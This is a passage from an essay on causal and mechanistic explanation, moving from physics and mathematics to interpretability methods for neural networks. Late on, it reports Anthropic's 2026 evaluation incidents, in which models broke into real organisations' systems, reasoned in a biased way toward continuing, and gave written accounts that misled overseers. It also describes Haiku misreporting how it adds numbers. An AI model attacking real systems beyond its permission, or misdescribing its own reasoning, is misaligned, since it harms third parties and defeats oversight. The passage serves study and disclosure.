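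It is debatable whether the dome is a proper Newtonian system. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Physics* explains, the force √r rises infinitely steeply at the top. This violates the Lipschitz condition, a limit on how fast a function may change that, when met, guarantees a single solution. The dome falls outside Newtonian physics if the theory includes such limits, but not if it consists only of Newton's laws. That seems to be a choice about what to call Newtonian physics, and a causal theorist would be unwise to depend on it.

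A better reply is that a causal principle can be useful without holding everywhere. Norton himself compares causes to caloric, the fluid that chemists once took heat to be. Heat is not a fluid, but it behaves like one along a metal bar, because no energy is being converted into other forms. Norton thinks parts of the world similarly behave as people expect causes to behave, and that causal talk is legitimate there. Explanations of fevers, crashes and nerve impulses only need causal talk to be legitimate in those cases.

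In *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), Norton no longer thinks the label "causal" must be empty. He agrees that the gravity of the Moon and Sun raises the tides, but argues that calling this causation adds no further fact. He finds Woodward's account useful because it identifies processes that people can exploit, such as the effect of blood pressure on strokes. He sees no point in using the word "causal" where nobody can intervene, as with the currents in the Earth's core that produce its magnetic field.

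This is a large concession to the causal realist, because the effect of blood pressure on strokes does not depend on what anyone thinks. Norton's restriction is also hard to maintain. Woodward's reply about the Moon and the tides also applies here, since established physics implies that weaker currents in the core would produce a weaker field. It would be odd if this became a causal fact only once someone invented a way to reach the core.

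If the laws of physics run equally well forwards and backwards in time, they still leave the direction of causation unexplained, but physics also includes facts about initial states. In 2016 physicists announced that they had detected gravitational waves, and concluded that two colliding black holes had produced them. To deduce the collision from the laws alone, they would have needed to know the state of an enormous region, and they had only a few local recordings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such inferences rely on the assumption that separate influences start out independent of one another, so that a match between distant events points to a common cause in their past. Final states are not independent in this way, and this difference may give causation its direction.

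Weaver, in *Causation in Physics* (2025), goes further and argues that electromagnetism and quantum mechanics themselves describe causes. Part of the evidence comes from experiments on the photoelectric effect, in which light drives electrons out of a metal. A causal account of explanation could be correct even if Weaver is wrong, because it requires causes only where people give causal explanations, whether or not fundamental physics also contains them.

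### The tower and the terrace

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued against the idea that explanation has a fixed nature. He held that science aims only at theories that are right about what people can observe. In his view, explaining is something people do with a theory once they have it, and what counts as an explanation depends on what they are asking.

On van Fraassen's account, someone who asks why a fact holds has in mind a contrast class, a set of alternatives that might have held instead, and a relevance relation, the kind of connection an answer should supply. His example is the question "Why is this conductor warped?" An engineer may want to know why this conductor is warped and the one beside it is not, or why it is warped now when it was straight last week. She may want to know what bent it, or what purpose its shape serves in the power station. A good answer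 is true and raises the fact's probability relative to the alternatives.

Van Fraassen told a story to show that even the direction of explanation depends on context. A guest at a country house complains that the shadow of a tower reaches the terrace. The host explains the shadow in the usual way, by the tower's height and the sun's position. Later a servant tells the guest that the host had killed a woman he loved where the tower now stands, and had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love. So the tower had to be that tall. Here the shadow seems to explain the height, the reverse of the flagpole case.

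Kitcher and Salmon replied in 1987 that the host's *wish* for a shadow of that length explains the tower's height, and the shadow itself does not. He had the wish before he built the tower. The tower would be just as tall if clouds had hidden the sun every evening since it was built.

They also objected that van Fraassen puts no limits on the relevance relation. If "astral influence" is defined as a relation between the positions of the planets at a given moment and any death that occurs then, the positions of the planets explain why a man died on Tuesday. A similar definition will make any truth explain any other. Van Fraassen can answer that when people want a scientific explanation, current science determines which relations count, and it does not recognise astral influence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this leaves very little theory. Scientists sometimes agree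 that a model is true but disagree about whether it explains anything, and consulting current science will not help them.

Van Fraassen could reply that nobody has done better, but that reply was stronger in 1980 than it is now. Woodward's test is not perfect, but it rules out astral influence without referring to anyone's interests, since moving the planets would not have saved the man. Van Fraassen was right about contrasts, and causal theorists can adopt them without giving anything up. What people want explained depends on their interests, but it doesn't follow that the correct answer to a given question also depends on them.

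### Explanation as unification

Kitcher agreed with Salmon about the planets but did not think that causes supplied the missing limit. In his view, science explains by deriving as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible. An argument pattern is a template, with blanks, rules for filling them, and an account of which lines follow from which. One that Newton's followers used over and over goes roughly like this:

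> The force on [body] is [force].  
> Force equals mass times acceleration.  
> So the acceleration of [body] is [force divided by its mass].  
> So the position of [body] at any time t is [formula].

The pattern gives the path of a planet when the force is the Sun's pull, and the path of a cannonball when the force is the Earth's pull. Kitcher also wanted patterns to be stringent, meaning they should restrict what can go in the blanks. Otherwise one pattern would be enough for everything: "God wants it to be the case that [anything], and whatever God wants happens, so [anything]." Kitcher's "explanatory store" is the set of patterns that best unifies what scientists believe at a given time, and an argument explains if it follows a pattern in the store.

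Kitcher's view directly opposes causal realism. He wrote that "the 'because' of causation is always derivative from the 'because' of explanation". In his view, people come to see the world as causes and effects by absorbing their culture's best efforts to give a unified account of it, and there is no separate causal order that those efforts could get right or wrong.

The direction of explanation is a good test of Kitcher's account, which has to recover it without mentioning causes. Scientists already use one pattern to derive the sizes of flagpoles, mountains and stars, based on how these things originated and what has happened to them since. Adding a second pattern, which derives an object's size from its shadow, would enlarge the store of patterns without yielding new conclusions. Replacing the old pattern with the new one would lose conclusions, since many objects cast no shadow. So on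 Kitcher's account, a flagpole's height explains its shadow, but not the reverse.

Eric Barnes found a case in which this reasoning fails. Newton's laws let an astronomer derive the planets' positions next year from their positions now, and their positions now from their positions next year. Both patterns of derivation use the same laws and the same sort of premises, and yield the same number of conclusions. Kitcher's account therefore gives no reason to prefer one to the other, but people think that the present explains the future and not the reverse. Someone who agrees with Russell that physics contains no such difference could accept this result, but Kitcher cannot easily do so, because he claimed that ordinary judgments about causal direction come from unification.

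Even in the flagpole case, the preferred pattern of explanation already looks causal, because one can't tell which past events belong to an object's "development" without knowing which of them altered it. Unification does better as an account of why some causal explanations are preferable to others. Newton's single explanation of the tides is better than a separate one for each harbour, and Strevens builds a preference for generality into his own theory. Salmon, too, came to favour what he called a "rapprochement" between unification and causes.

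### Strawberries, bridges and knots

A mother has 23 strawberries and three children. She fails every time she tries to share the strawberries equally without cutting any. Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, holds that the explanation is simply that 23 is not divisible by three.

Lange's other examples include a trefoil knot, which nobody can untie without cutting it, and the bridges of Königsberg. In 1735 the town had seven bridges joining four areas of land, and nobody ever managed a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. Anyone who passes through an area arrives by one bridge and leaves by another, so only the areas where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges. In Königsberg, all four areas had an odd number, with five bridges in one area and three in each of the others.

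An explanation can use mathematics and still be causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* gives the example of Halley's comet, whose period of about 75 years astronomers explain with equations that represent the effects of gravity. Lange also thinks that a non-causal explanation can include causes. The number of strawberries may well be a cause of the mother's failure. He argues that the explanation is still non-causal because her failure is more inevitable than any causal law could make it, and she would have failed even if the laws of physics were different.

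Some explanations are hard to classify as causal or non-causal. If someone throws a bundle of sticks spinning into the air and photographs them, more will be close to horizontal than close to vertical, because there are more ways to be horizontal. A stick that is equally likely to point in any direction has a 50 per cent chance of being within 30 degrees of horizontal, and about a 13 per cent chance of being within 30 degrees of vertical. Peter Lipton offered this as a non-causal explanation. Lange hesitates to call it one, because it depends on how the sticks were thrown. If they all spun end over end about horizontal axes, they would be vertical as often as horizontal.

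Craver and Povich (2017) object in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations* that Lange's examples can be reversed as easily as the flagpole example. If Mary has just shared all her strawberries equally among her three children, she cannot have started with 23, because three does not divide 23. This reasoning is valid and uses the same arithmetic, but it does not explain how many strawberries she had. Likewise, a walk that crossed every bridge in a town exactly once would prove that at most two areas had an odd number of bridges, but the town has that layout because of the people who built the bridges. Craver and Povich conclude that the mathematics has no direction of its own, so the direction of explanation must come from facts about the world, such as that the children's portions come out of the pile.

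According to *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations* (2020), Lange answers that in a genuine case the non-mathematical fact is part of the task or arrangement being asked about. Anyone who asks why the mother failed takes it as given that she was sharing out 23 strawberries, but nobody who asks how many she had takes it as given that she shared them equally. This blocks the reversal, but it relies on what people take for granted when they ask, and critics faulted van Fraassen for the same sort of appeal to context.

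The reversals do not show that causal accounts are right either. Craver and Povich say that the facts that supply the direction need not be causal, and could also be regularities or relations between wholes and parts. Their argument defends the ontic conception, which holds that explanation depends on facts about the natural world, not that those facts are always causes.

Strevens does make that stronger claim in a 2018 essay, where he argues that mathematics in such cases helps people grasp which causal factors made a difference and which did not. The number of strawberries, 23, made a difference to the mother's failure, but the order in which she handed them out did not. The bridges fit this reading well, because an eighth bridge between two of the areas that had three bridges would have left only two areas with an odd number, making the walk possible.

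Strevens is convincing about single failures. If we ask why the mother failed to share 23 strawberries equally among three children this afternoon, we can cite the number of strawberries as a cause, since she would have succeeded with one more. He is less convincing about why *nobody* can share 23 strawberries equally among three children. That question fixes the number at 23, so no one can change it and see what happens. The attempts have different causal histories, but they all fail for the same arithmetical reason.

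Other examples can be separated into a causal question and a mathematical one. Some cicadas emerge every 13 years, and biologists have suggested that prime-numbered cycles help them avoid predators. A predator with a four-year cycle would coincide with a 12-year cicada at every emergence, but with a 13-year cicada only once every 52 years. The arithmetic explains why the 13-year cycle leads to fewer meetings, but why the insects have that cycle is a causal question about which cicadas survived and bred.

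### Networks and minimal models

The Königsberg case is also a simple topological explanation, which depends only on a pattern of connections. The philosopher Philippe Huneman argues that biologists give such explanations too. Suppose that in a food web of 100 species, five have many links to other species and the rest have few. Losing a species at random will probably do little damage, because 95 of the 100 have few links. This explanation does not describe how any species catches its prey, and it would apply equally to an airline's routes.

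But these connections are causal, unlike the arithmetic in the strawberry example. A link in the web means that one species eats another, and adding or removing links would change what happens when a species dies out. Woodward's account can therefore include the explanation as it stands. The explanation seems to be causal, though it is highly abstract and describes no mechanism.

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice's "Minimal Model Explanations" (2014) raises a harder problem. Water in a pipe flows fastest in the middle and hardly at all near the walls, and a graph of its speed across the pipe is a parabola. Physicists can reproduce this parabola with a model that barely resembles water, in which identical particles hop between points on a triangular grid. When particles meet, a simple rule changes their directions but preserves their number and total momentum.

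A causal theorist will probably say that the model explains the flow because it shares the causes that matter with real water, such as collisions that conserve momentum. Batterman and Rice answer that a list of shared features leaves out the most important part, which is why those features are *enough*. In their view, we explain the flow by showing that all the other details are irrelevant. Physicists do this through renormalisation, repeatedly redescribing systems at coarser scales to see which differences between them disappear. Systems that become alike belong to the same universality class.

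An example from statistics shows the same idea. Suppose we start with a long list of independent random numbers that average zero and have a finite spread. We replace each pair with its sum divided by √2, then do the same to the new list, and so on. Each round leaves the spread unchanged but divides the skewness, or lopsidedness, of the distribution by √2, so only 1/32 of it is left after ten rounds. Other differences in shape fade too, and the numbers end up following a bell curve whatever distribution they started with.

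Strevens can treat much of this as causal, because his procedure removes details that make no difference to the outcome. When we learn that the shape of water molecules has no effect on the parabola, we learn something about what influences the flow. But this reply does not cover the statistical example. The bell curve appears with dice, measurement errors and numbers from a computer, which need not have any causes in common. They share a structure, and a theorem about that structure explains why their sums behave alike.

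### All explanation, or one kind

Causal theorists have never agreed on how broadly their accounts apply. Strevens and many of the new mechanists hold that all explanations of why or how something happens are causal, at least in an extended sense. Woodward's theory allows for non-causal explanations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The wider claim now looks doubtful. One can defend it by counting any information about what does or doesn't matter as causal, but then a theorem about random numbers becomes a causal explanation, and the word "causal" no longer excludes much.

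The narrower claim, that explaining a particular event or how a particular system works requires citing causes, is much better supported. None of these critics has given a satisfactory explanation of either kind that leaves causes out. Van Fraassen's account cannot, without an added restriction, rule out explaining events by the positions of the planets. Kitcher's allows the planets' later positions to explain their earlier ones as well as the reverse. Lange argues that some explanations are not causal, but he does not try to replace causal explanations of particular events and systems.

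Both kinds of explanation apply to neural networks. Suppose a lender wants a single neuron to approve applicants who have exactly one of two existing loans, and refuse those who have both or neither. The neuron adds up a constant b, a weight v if the applicant has the first loan and a weight w if he has the second, and it approves him if the total is above zero. Training will never succeed, and the reason is mathematical:

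> Approve the first loan alone: v + b > 0  
> Approve the second loan alone: w + b > 0  
> Refuse neither: b ≤ 0  
> Refuse both: v + w + b ≤ 0

Adding the first two lines gives v + w + 2b > 0, and adding the last two gives v + w + 2b ≤ 0. No weights can satisfy both, so describing how the training went would not improve this explanation. Researchers who hope for law-like theories of deep learning want similarly general results. But an applicant whom the neuron has wrongly refused is asking about one output of one set of weights. Those weights could have been different, and changing them could have changed the decision.

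## The case that a network's decisions can be explained by its mechanism

Several philosophers and engineers hold that an applicant wrongly refused by a network can, in principle, learn what caused the refusal, through the kind of explanation physiologists gave for the nerve impulse. They regard a trained network as a mechanism in the new mechanists' sense, with parts that do things and an organisation through which the parts produce a decision. Research that looks for such mechanisms is called mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) classes it with attempts to explain AI systems to theorists, who form and test hypotheses, rather than to the public.

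### Networks as mechanisms

Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that no collection of results from the usual tools for explaining AI shows how a system works as a whole, so nobody can use those results to foresee what it will do with unfamiliar inputs. One popular tool, LIME, shows which features of an input counted most towards a single classification. Others tell a refused applicant what he would have had to change to get the loan. Kästner and Crook accept that these tools help in particular cases.

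Their example is CLIP, an image model that learned to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A tool can correctly highlight the label as what mattered in that picture without explaining why CLIP relies on the label when the apple is in plain view. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, and could then explain the mistake and predict how CLIP would respond to other written labels. A similar weakness in an airport weapons scanner would be dangerous.

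Kästner and Crook conclude that researchers should investigate a sufficiently complex system as biologists investigate organisms. Engineers choose the number of layers and the training procedure, but they do not choose the organisation that training produces, so the design will not reveal it. Researchers can instead use decomposition and localisation, the methods that Bechtel and Richardson found in the life sciences, and experiment on the parts.

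Rabiza (2024) argues in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* that networks fit Machamer, Darden and Craver's (2000) definition of a mechanism, which requires entities and activities that lead from a starting condition to a finish. In an image classifier, the process starts when an image reaches a network whose weights are already set. Small filters slide across the image and respond to edges and curves, a simple function turns negative results into zero, and another step merges neighbouring results. Later layers combine edges into larger shapes, such as eyes and noses. The process finishes when the last layer turns its totals into a probability for each class.

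An artificial neuron is a step in a calculation and lacks the size and location of a sodium channel, so one might doubt that it is an entity at all. Rabiza assumes that artificial neurons are mathematical abstractions of parts of the hardware, but grants that this needs more discussion. The assumption is shaky because a chip can use the same circuits for thousands of neurons in turn. Strevens's black boxes offer a better defence. They let us leave out the chip and explain the output by how the activations depend on one another, which an experimenter can test by changing the activations.

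A more serious difficulty is that the conclusion follows too easily, because every network meets the minimal definition of a mechanism, and so does a spreadsheet. A list of every multiplication in a network already gives its parts, their activities and their organisation, but the model remains just as opaque. Rabiza concedes that single neurons are seldom good units of explanation and looks to features and circuits instead. Whether a network has intelligible parts of that intermediate size is an empirical question, and superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons, complicates it.

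### Four conditions and a conjecture

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out what an explanation of this kind has to be like. They give four conditions:

- It is **model-level**: it concerns the network, which turns a text into probabilities for what comes next, and leaves aside the surrounding software that picks a continuation or calls other programs.
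- It is **ontic**: the things it mentions really exist in the network and are not just convenient fictions.
- It is **causal-mechanistic**: it goes step by step from input to output, with no unexplained gaps.
- It is **falsifiable**: some possible result would show it to be wrong.

The first condition excludes explaining a chatbot's answer by the reasoning it wrote out beforehand, because producing that text takes many runs of the network within a larger system. The third condition excludes mere correlations and explanations by purpose, such as saying that the heart exists to pump blood.

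Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "ontic" in a weaker sense than Craver, who holds that an explanation can be the mechanism itself. For them, an explanation is still something that a person grasps, and the best one depends partly on that person's concepts and purposes. This is consistent with their ontic view because the network still determines whether an explanation is correct. People's purposes determine only which correct explanation serves them best, and most causal realists could accept that.

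Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness in their account of what makes an explanation correct. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it correctly predicts the network's outputs. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it describes match the network's activations at each layer. For example, suppose one program adds 36 and 59 by carrying digits, and another looks up the answer in a stored table of sums. If the two programs always agree, a description of the first is behaviourally faithful to the second, but it is a false account of how the second works.

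People may still be unable to understand a faithful explanation. A network might rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which matter to its outputs but which nobody could translate into human terms. The strong form of their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, however, is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of such an intelligence, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. Both forms apply only to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define.

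They offer the principle as a conjecture and give no arguments for its truth, but they do argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless at least the weak form holds. If the conjecture is false, a network's decisions would still have explanations on the ontic conception, but nobody could use them. Many of those decisions would have no explanation at all on the epistemic conception. Nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture, so the best available evidence comes from attempts to explain particular networks.

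### Experiments on a network

Researchers who try to explain a network's decisions by its mechanism have one great advantage over neuroscientists, which is easier access to the system they study. Hodgkin and Huxley needed a nerve fibre thick enough to take an electrode, and a drug that blocks one kind of channel may have other effects. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a researcher can read every activation in a network exactly, repeat any run with the same result, and change any number at any stage as precisely as she likes. She can also copy the whole network, alter one copy and keep the other for comparison, which nobody can do with a brain.

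These experiments come very close to Woodward's ideal. When an experimenter overwrites one activation, the other neurons in the same layer keep their values, so any effect on the output must come through that activation.

In an ablation, a researcher switches a component off. In the lender's toy network, setting neuron B to zero raised the refused applicant's score to 2.5. Setting A to zero instead lowers the score to −2.5, so A had been raising his score. But zero is not always a neutral value. If a neuron's activation is usually about 5, setting it to zero may disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to its normal role. Researchers therefore often substitute the component's average over many inputs. If B averages 0.4 across all applicants, the refused applicant's score becomes 2 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.3. He still gets the loan, but B appears to matter less than when it was set to zero.

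Activation patching takes the substitute value from another run of the same network. For a language model, it might go like this:

1. Run the model on a sentence and store its activations. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". This is the clean run.
2. Run the model on an altered sentence that calls for a different output. If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right continuation is "John".
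3. Run the altered sentence again, but replace one component's activation with the one stored from the clean run.
4. Measure how far the output moves back towards "Mary".

If the model now favours "Mary" although the correct name for the sentence is "John", that component carries information about which name to give. In the toy network, overwriting B with zero was a patch as well as an ablation, because zero is B's activation when the applicant's debts are 2. Patching copies a value that the network produces on some input, so it comes closer than most ablations to meeting the new mechanists' requirement that a forced change be of the same kind and size as a normal one.

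### An early circuit

The sentence about John and Mary comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the best-known early attempt to explain a language model's behaviour in this way. They studied GPT-2 small, which was a modest-sized model even at the time. The task is to name the person who receives the drink, which linguists would call identifying the indirect object.

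The components in this case were attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. GPT-2 small has 144 of them. By intervening on the model, Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes by what they do. Some heads detect that a name has already occurred. "S-inhibition" heads suppress the repeated name (S stands for the subject, John). "Name-mover" heads then supply the name that remains. Together, the heads find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other.

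Wang and colleagues tested the circuit for faithfulness (whether it does the task as the whole model does), completeness (whether it includes everything the model uses for the task) and minimality (whether it includes anything unnecessary). The results supported their explanation but also pointed to gaps in it, so the 26 heads recover the behaviour only in part. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model is 79.7 per cent accurate on the task. An account of how the model finds the right name does not yet explain why it goes wrong on roughly one sentence in five.

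The circuit is a constitutive explanation of how the model performs this kind of task, which is what the auditor asked. Whether a rival circuit would pass the same tests is a separate question.

### Attribution graphs

Attention heads are large components that do many jobs, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, present a method that uses smaller and more intelligible units. They describe a five-stage procedure for drawing an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps by which a model got from a particular input to a particular output.

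Researchers build a substitute for the model's ordinary neurons by training a second network to reproduce their output with a much larger set of units, called features, few of which are active at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the largest substitute had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on average for each piece of text. Many features have a recognisable meaning. For example, one activates on text about Texas and another on numbers that end in 6.

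The substitute had a normalised error of 21.7 per cent for Haiku. To match the original model on one chosen input, the researchers add correction terms that cancel the error exactly. They also copy the original's attention pattern (which earlier positions each head draws on) and hold it fixed.

**Calculate the connections.** With attention fixed, each feature affects later ones in a simple way:

> effect of feature s on feature t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

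The effects that arrive at a feature add up to a total, and a function of that total determines whether the feature activates. In the toy network's graph for the refused applicant, the arrow from A to the score would have a value of 2, and the arrow from B to the score would have a value of −3.

A graph for even a short text can have millions of arrows. Software removes the parts that contribute least, which typically leaves a tenth of the features and arithmetic terms and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. A researcher then reads examples of text on which each feature activates, names the feature, and groups features that play the same role. People did this by hand in 2025. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model does it, instructed to put the 50 most influential features into meaningful groups and to prefer names that make the graph easy to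 read. That last instruction shows how much the groups depend on what helps a reader, much as Hall suggested for judgments of which processes are alike.

The graph describes the substitute model, which might reach the same output as the original by a different route. Researchers therefore test the graph by suppressing or boosting a group of features in the original model and checking whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Across many pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence shown in the graph and the effect of ablating the earlier feature on the later one.

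Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Haiku. Given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph showed that it used both routes. To test the two-step route, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features they had found by using the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model then answered "Sacramento".

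The best argument for looking inside a network is that the same output can come from a shallow association or from something more like reasoning. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) illustrates this with another of Lindsey and colleagues' graphs. They described to Haiku a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea, and asked what other symptom a doctor should ask about. Its leading answer was visual disturbances. The graph showed how Haiku reached this answer, which a doctor could not have known from the answer alone. The details of the case had activated a feature for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, alongside features for a rival diagnosis of gallbladder trouble. The pre-eclampsia feature had then activated features for symptoms that would confirm it.

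Strictly, these graphs do not meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's third condition, because they leave gaps in the causal chain. Nobody can interpret the correction terms. Because attention is held fixed, a graph also shows what information moved between positions but not why the attention heads moved it. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the inputs they tried. Their examples are evidence that some decisions have a mechanism people can follow, but weaker evidence that most do.

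### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku answers simple sums without writing out any working. The graph for 36 + 59 shows that it works on the size of the answer and the last digit separately and at the same time, instead of using the method children learn at school.

One path tracks approximate size. Features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for a sum near 92. Another path tracks only final digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which activates a feature for a sum ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues also found a path of intermediate precision. The paths finally combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

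Lindsey and colleagues call the feature for "6 and 9" a lookup-table feature, because it works like one entry in a memorised table of single-digit sums. Ameisen and colleagues show that the network needs some such intermediate step. A feature activates when its total is positive, and if it draws directly on the two numbers, its total is a contribution from the first plus a contribution from the second plus a constant. It follows that

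> total(1, 4) + total(2, 3) = total(1, 3) + total(2, 4)

since the same contributions appear on both sides. If a feature activates for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both totals on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature will then also activate for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and so it cannot stand for "the sum is 5". This is close kin to the proof that one neuron cannot approve applicants with exactly one of two loans. The arithmetic explains why the network needs an intermediate step, and the graph shows which one it uses.

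To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set the activations of each group of features, one group at a time, to the negative of their original values. Suppressing the features for a final 6 shut down the last-digit path but left the approximate path mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. Suppressing the features for approximate size did the reverse. These results resemble the evidence from nerve cells, where different chemicals block the sodium and potassium currents. Suppressing the "6 and 9" feature spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, as expected if the model still had the rough size but had lost the last digit.

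Some of the results are harder to explain. The answer 98 has the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the remaining 9 had been added to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should give 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers. The interventions are also unnaturally strong. They make a feature's activation negative, when it is normally zero or above. The network would never produce such a value itself, and this may cause some of the effects. The separation of the two paths is much better supported than any explanation of why the answer was 98.

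When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. They drew a graph for this longer conversation too and found the same features behind the answer as before, so the model had described the school method but used a different one. They attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned what an explanation of a sum looks like from the many explanations in its training text. The features that do the sum arose because they gave correct answers, and nothing in training required the model's explanation to match them.

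The graph explains why this input gave this output, which is the kind of question the applicant asks. The graph alone would not show how the model adds in general, but Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 and 9" feature active in very different texts. In one, a list of references, the model had to supply the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal began was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When they replaced the "6 and 9" feature with the one for "9 and 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998. This finding partly answers the auditor's question, because it identifies a part that does the same job across many tasks. Neither the graph nor this finding explains why training produced this method.

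### Explaining the cybersecurity incidents of 2026

Researchers chose those examples partly because the method worked on them. In 2026 Anthropic had to explain model behaviour that it had not picked as an example. It had been testing whether its models could break into a fictional organisation's computers. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and several broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three such incidents in July.

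Anthropic at first considered these closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that the internet they could reach was a simulation and so seemed to have attacked real targets by mistake. In September, in a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, the company revised this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what it wrote. Haiku's account of its arithmetic had shown the danger of relying on a model's statements about itself on a much smaller scale.

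Anthropic now named two main causes besides the misconfiguration: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way favours carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. In the most serious case, which involved the model Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident itself, the model had clearly said that the system was real after only about 1 per cent of its actions.

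Most of the evidence about causes came from editing the record of an incident and rerunning the model from the edited point. At one such point, adding signs that the target was real raised the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 wrote that it might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted against the target anyway stayed at about 45 per cent. What the model wrote about its surroundings therefore made little difference to its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous. Adding a line stating outright that the target was live on the public internet stopped the model from going ahead by that route in every rerun, although in 22 per cent of these reruns the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

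Anthropic also found what it called a momentum effect. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of reruns if it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40 per cent if it came three steps earlier. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was authorised, and that assumption was the decisive factor. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed its behaviour. A notice that access was not permitted cut how often it engaged with the target from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

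These are causal findings by Woodward's test, because each edit changes one thing in the record, leaves the rest alone, and shows whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic notes that the edited records can't fully reproduce the original conditions, and that they already contain the model's earlier misconduct, which may encourage more. The two main causes are weaker as explanations than the particular findings behind them. Saying that a model acted recklessly because of its recklessness explains little, whereas the finding that it would have stopped if told it lacked permission identifies something that made a difference.

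The evidence from inside the models was weaker. Anthropic used one tool that turns activations into a paragraph of English. At 234 points where Mythos 5 had called its surroundings simulated, this tool produced a description suggesting that the surroundings were real in 44 cases, or 19 per cent. In 103 of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions, its descriptions suggested that the model was rationalising. A second tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. It found traces of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the surroundings simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar text.

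Anthropic calls these results weakly suggestive. The first tool's output sometimes includes false details, and a model writing out an argument for continuing may produce activations that look like "building a justification" simply because the text is a justification. The company said it still trusted the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions more than either tool, because researchers have more experience interpreting that kind of evidence. That is a reasonable judgment about immature tools, but the written reasoning had misled the company in July.

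The assessment therefore answers the question about particular events fairly well, but mostly without describing a mechanism. It identifies circumstances that would have changed what the models did, but describes little of how the parts inside them turned those circumstances into actions. An attribution graph could not easily fill this gap, because it traces one short piece of output, and Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions during its incident, each with its own text. The assessment bears less directly on the auditor's question. Newer models took harmful actions less often in simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident, at rates of roughly 30 per cent compared with 80, but these rates measure a tendency without showing how it works.

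Anthropic also tried to answer the developer's question of why training had produced models that reason this way. It found examples of biased reasoning in its training records, but these did not become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a single root cause. Adding more exercises designed to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. The company thinks the added exercises may be why its newer models do better, but their success does not show what caused the bias.

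## The case for explaining machine decisions without the mechanism

Anthropic explained much of what its models did in the 2026 incidents by editing the record and seeing what changed. It learned less from looking inside the models. Some lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists think most machine decisions can be explained in a similar way. People who ask about a decision usually want to know what would have changed it, or whether to trust the next one, and on this view we can often tell them without describing how the network's parts produced the output. Such an explanation can still be causal, because on this view a causal explanation of a decision doesn't have to include a mechanism.

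### A refused loan

Suppose a lender uses a simpler rule than the toy network's, with income and debt in thousands of pounds:

> score = income − 2 × debt  
> approve if the score is at least 10

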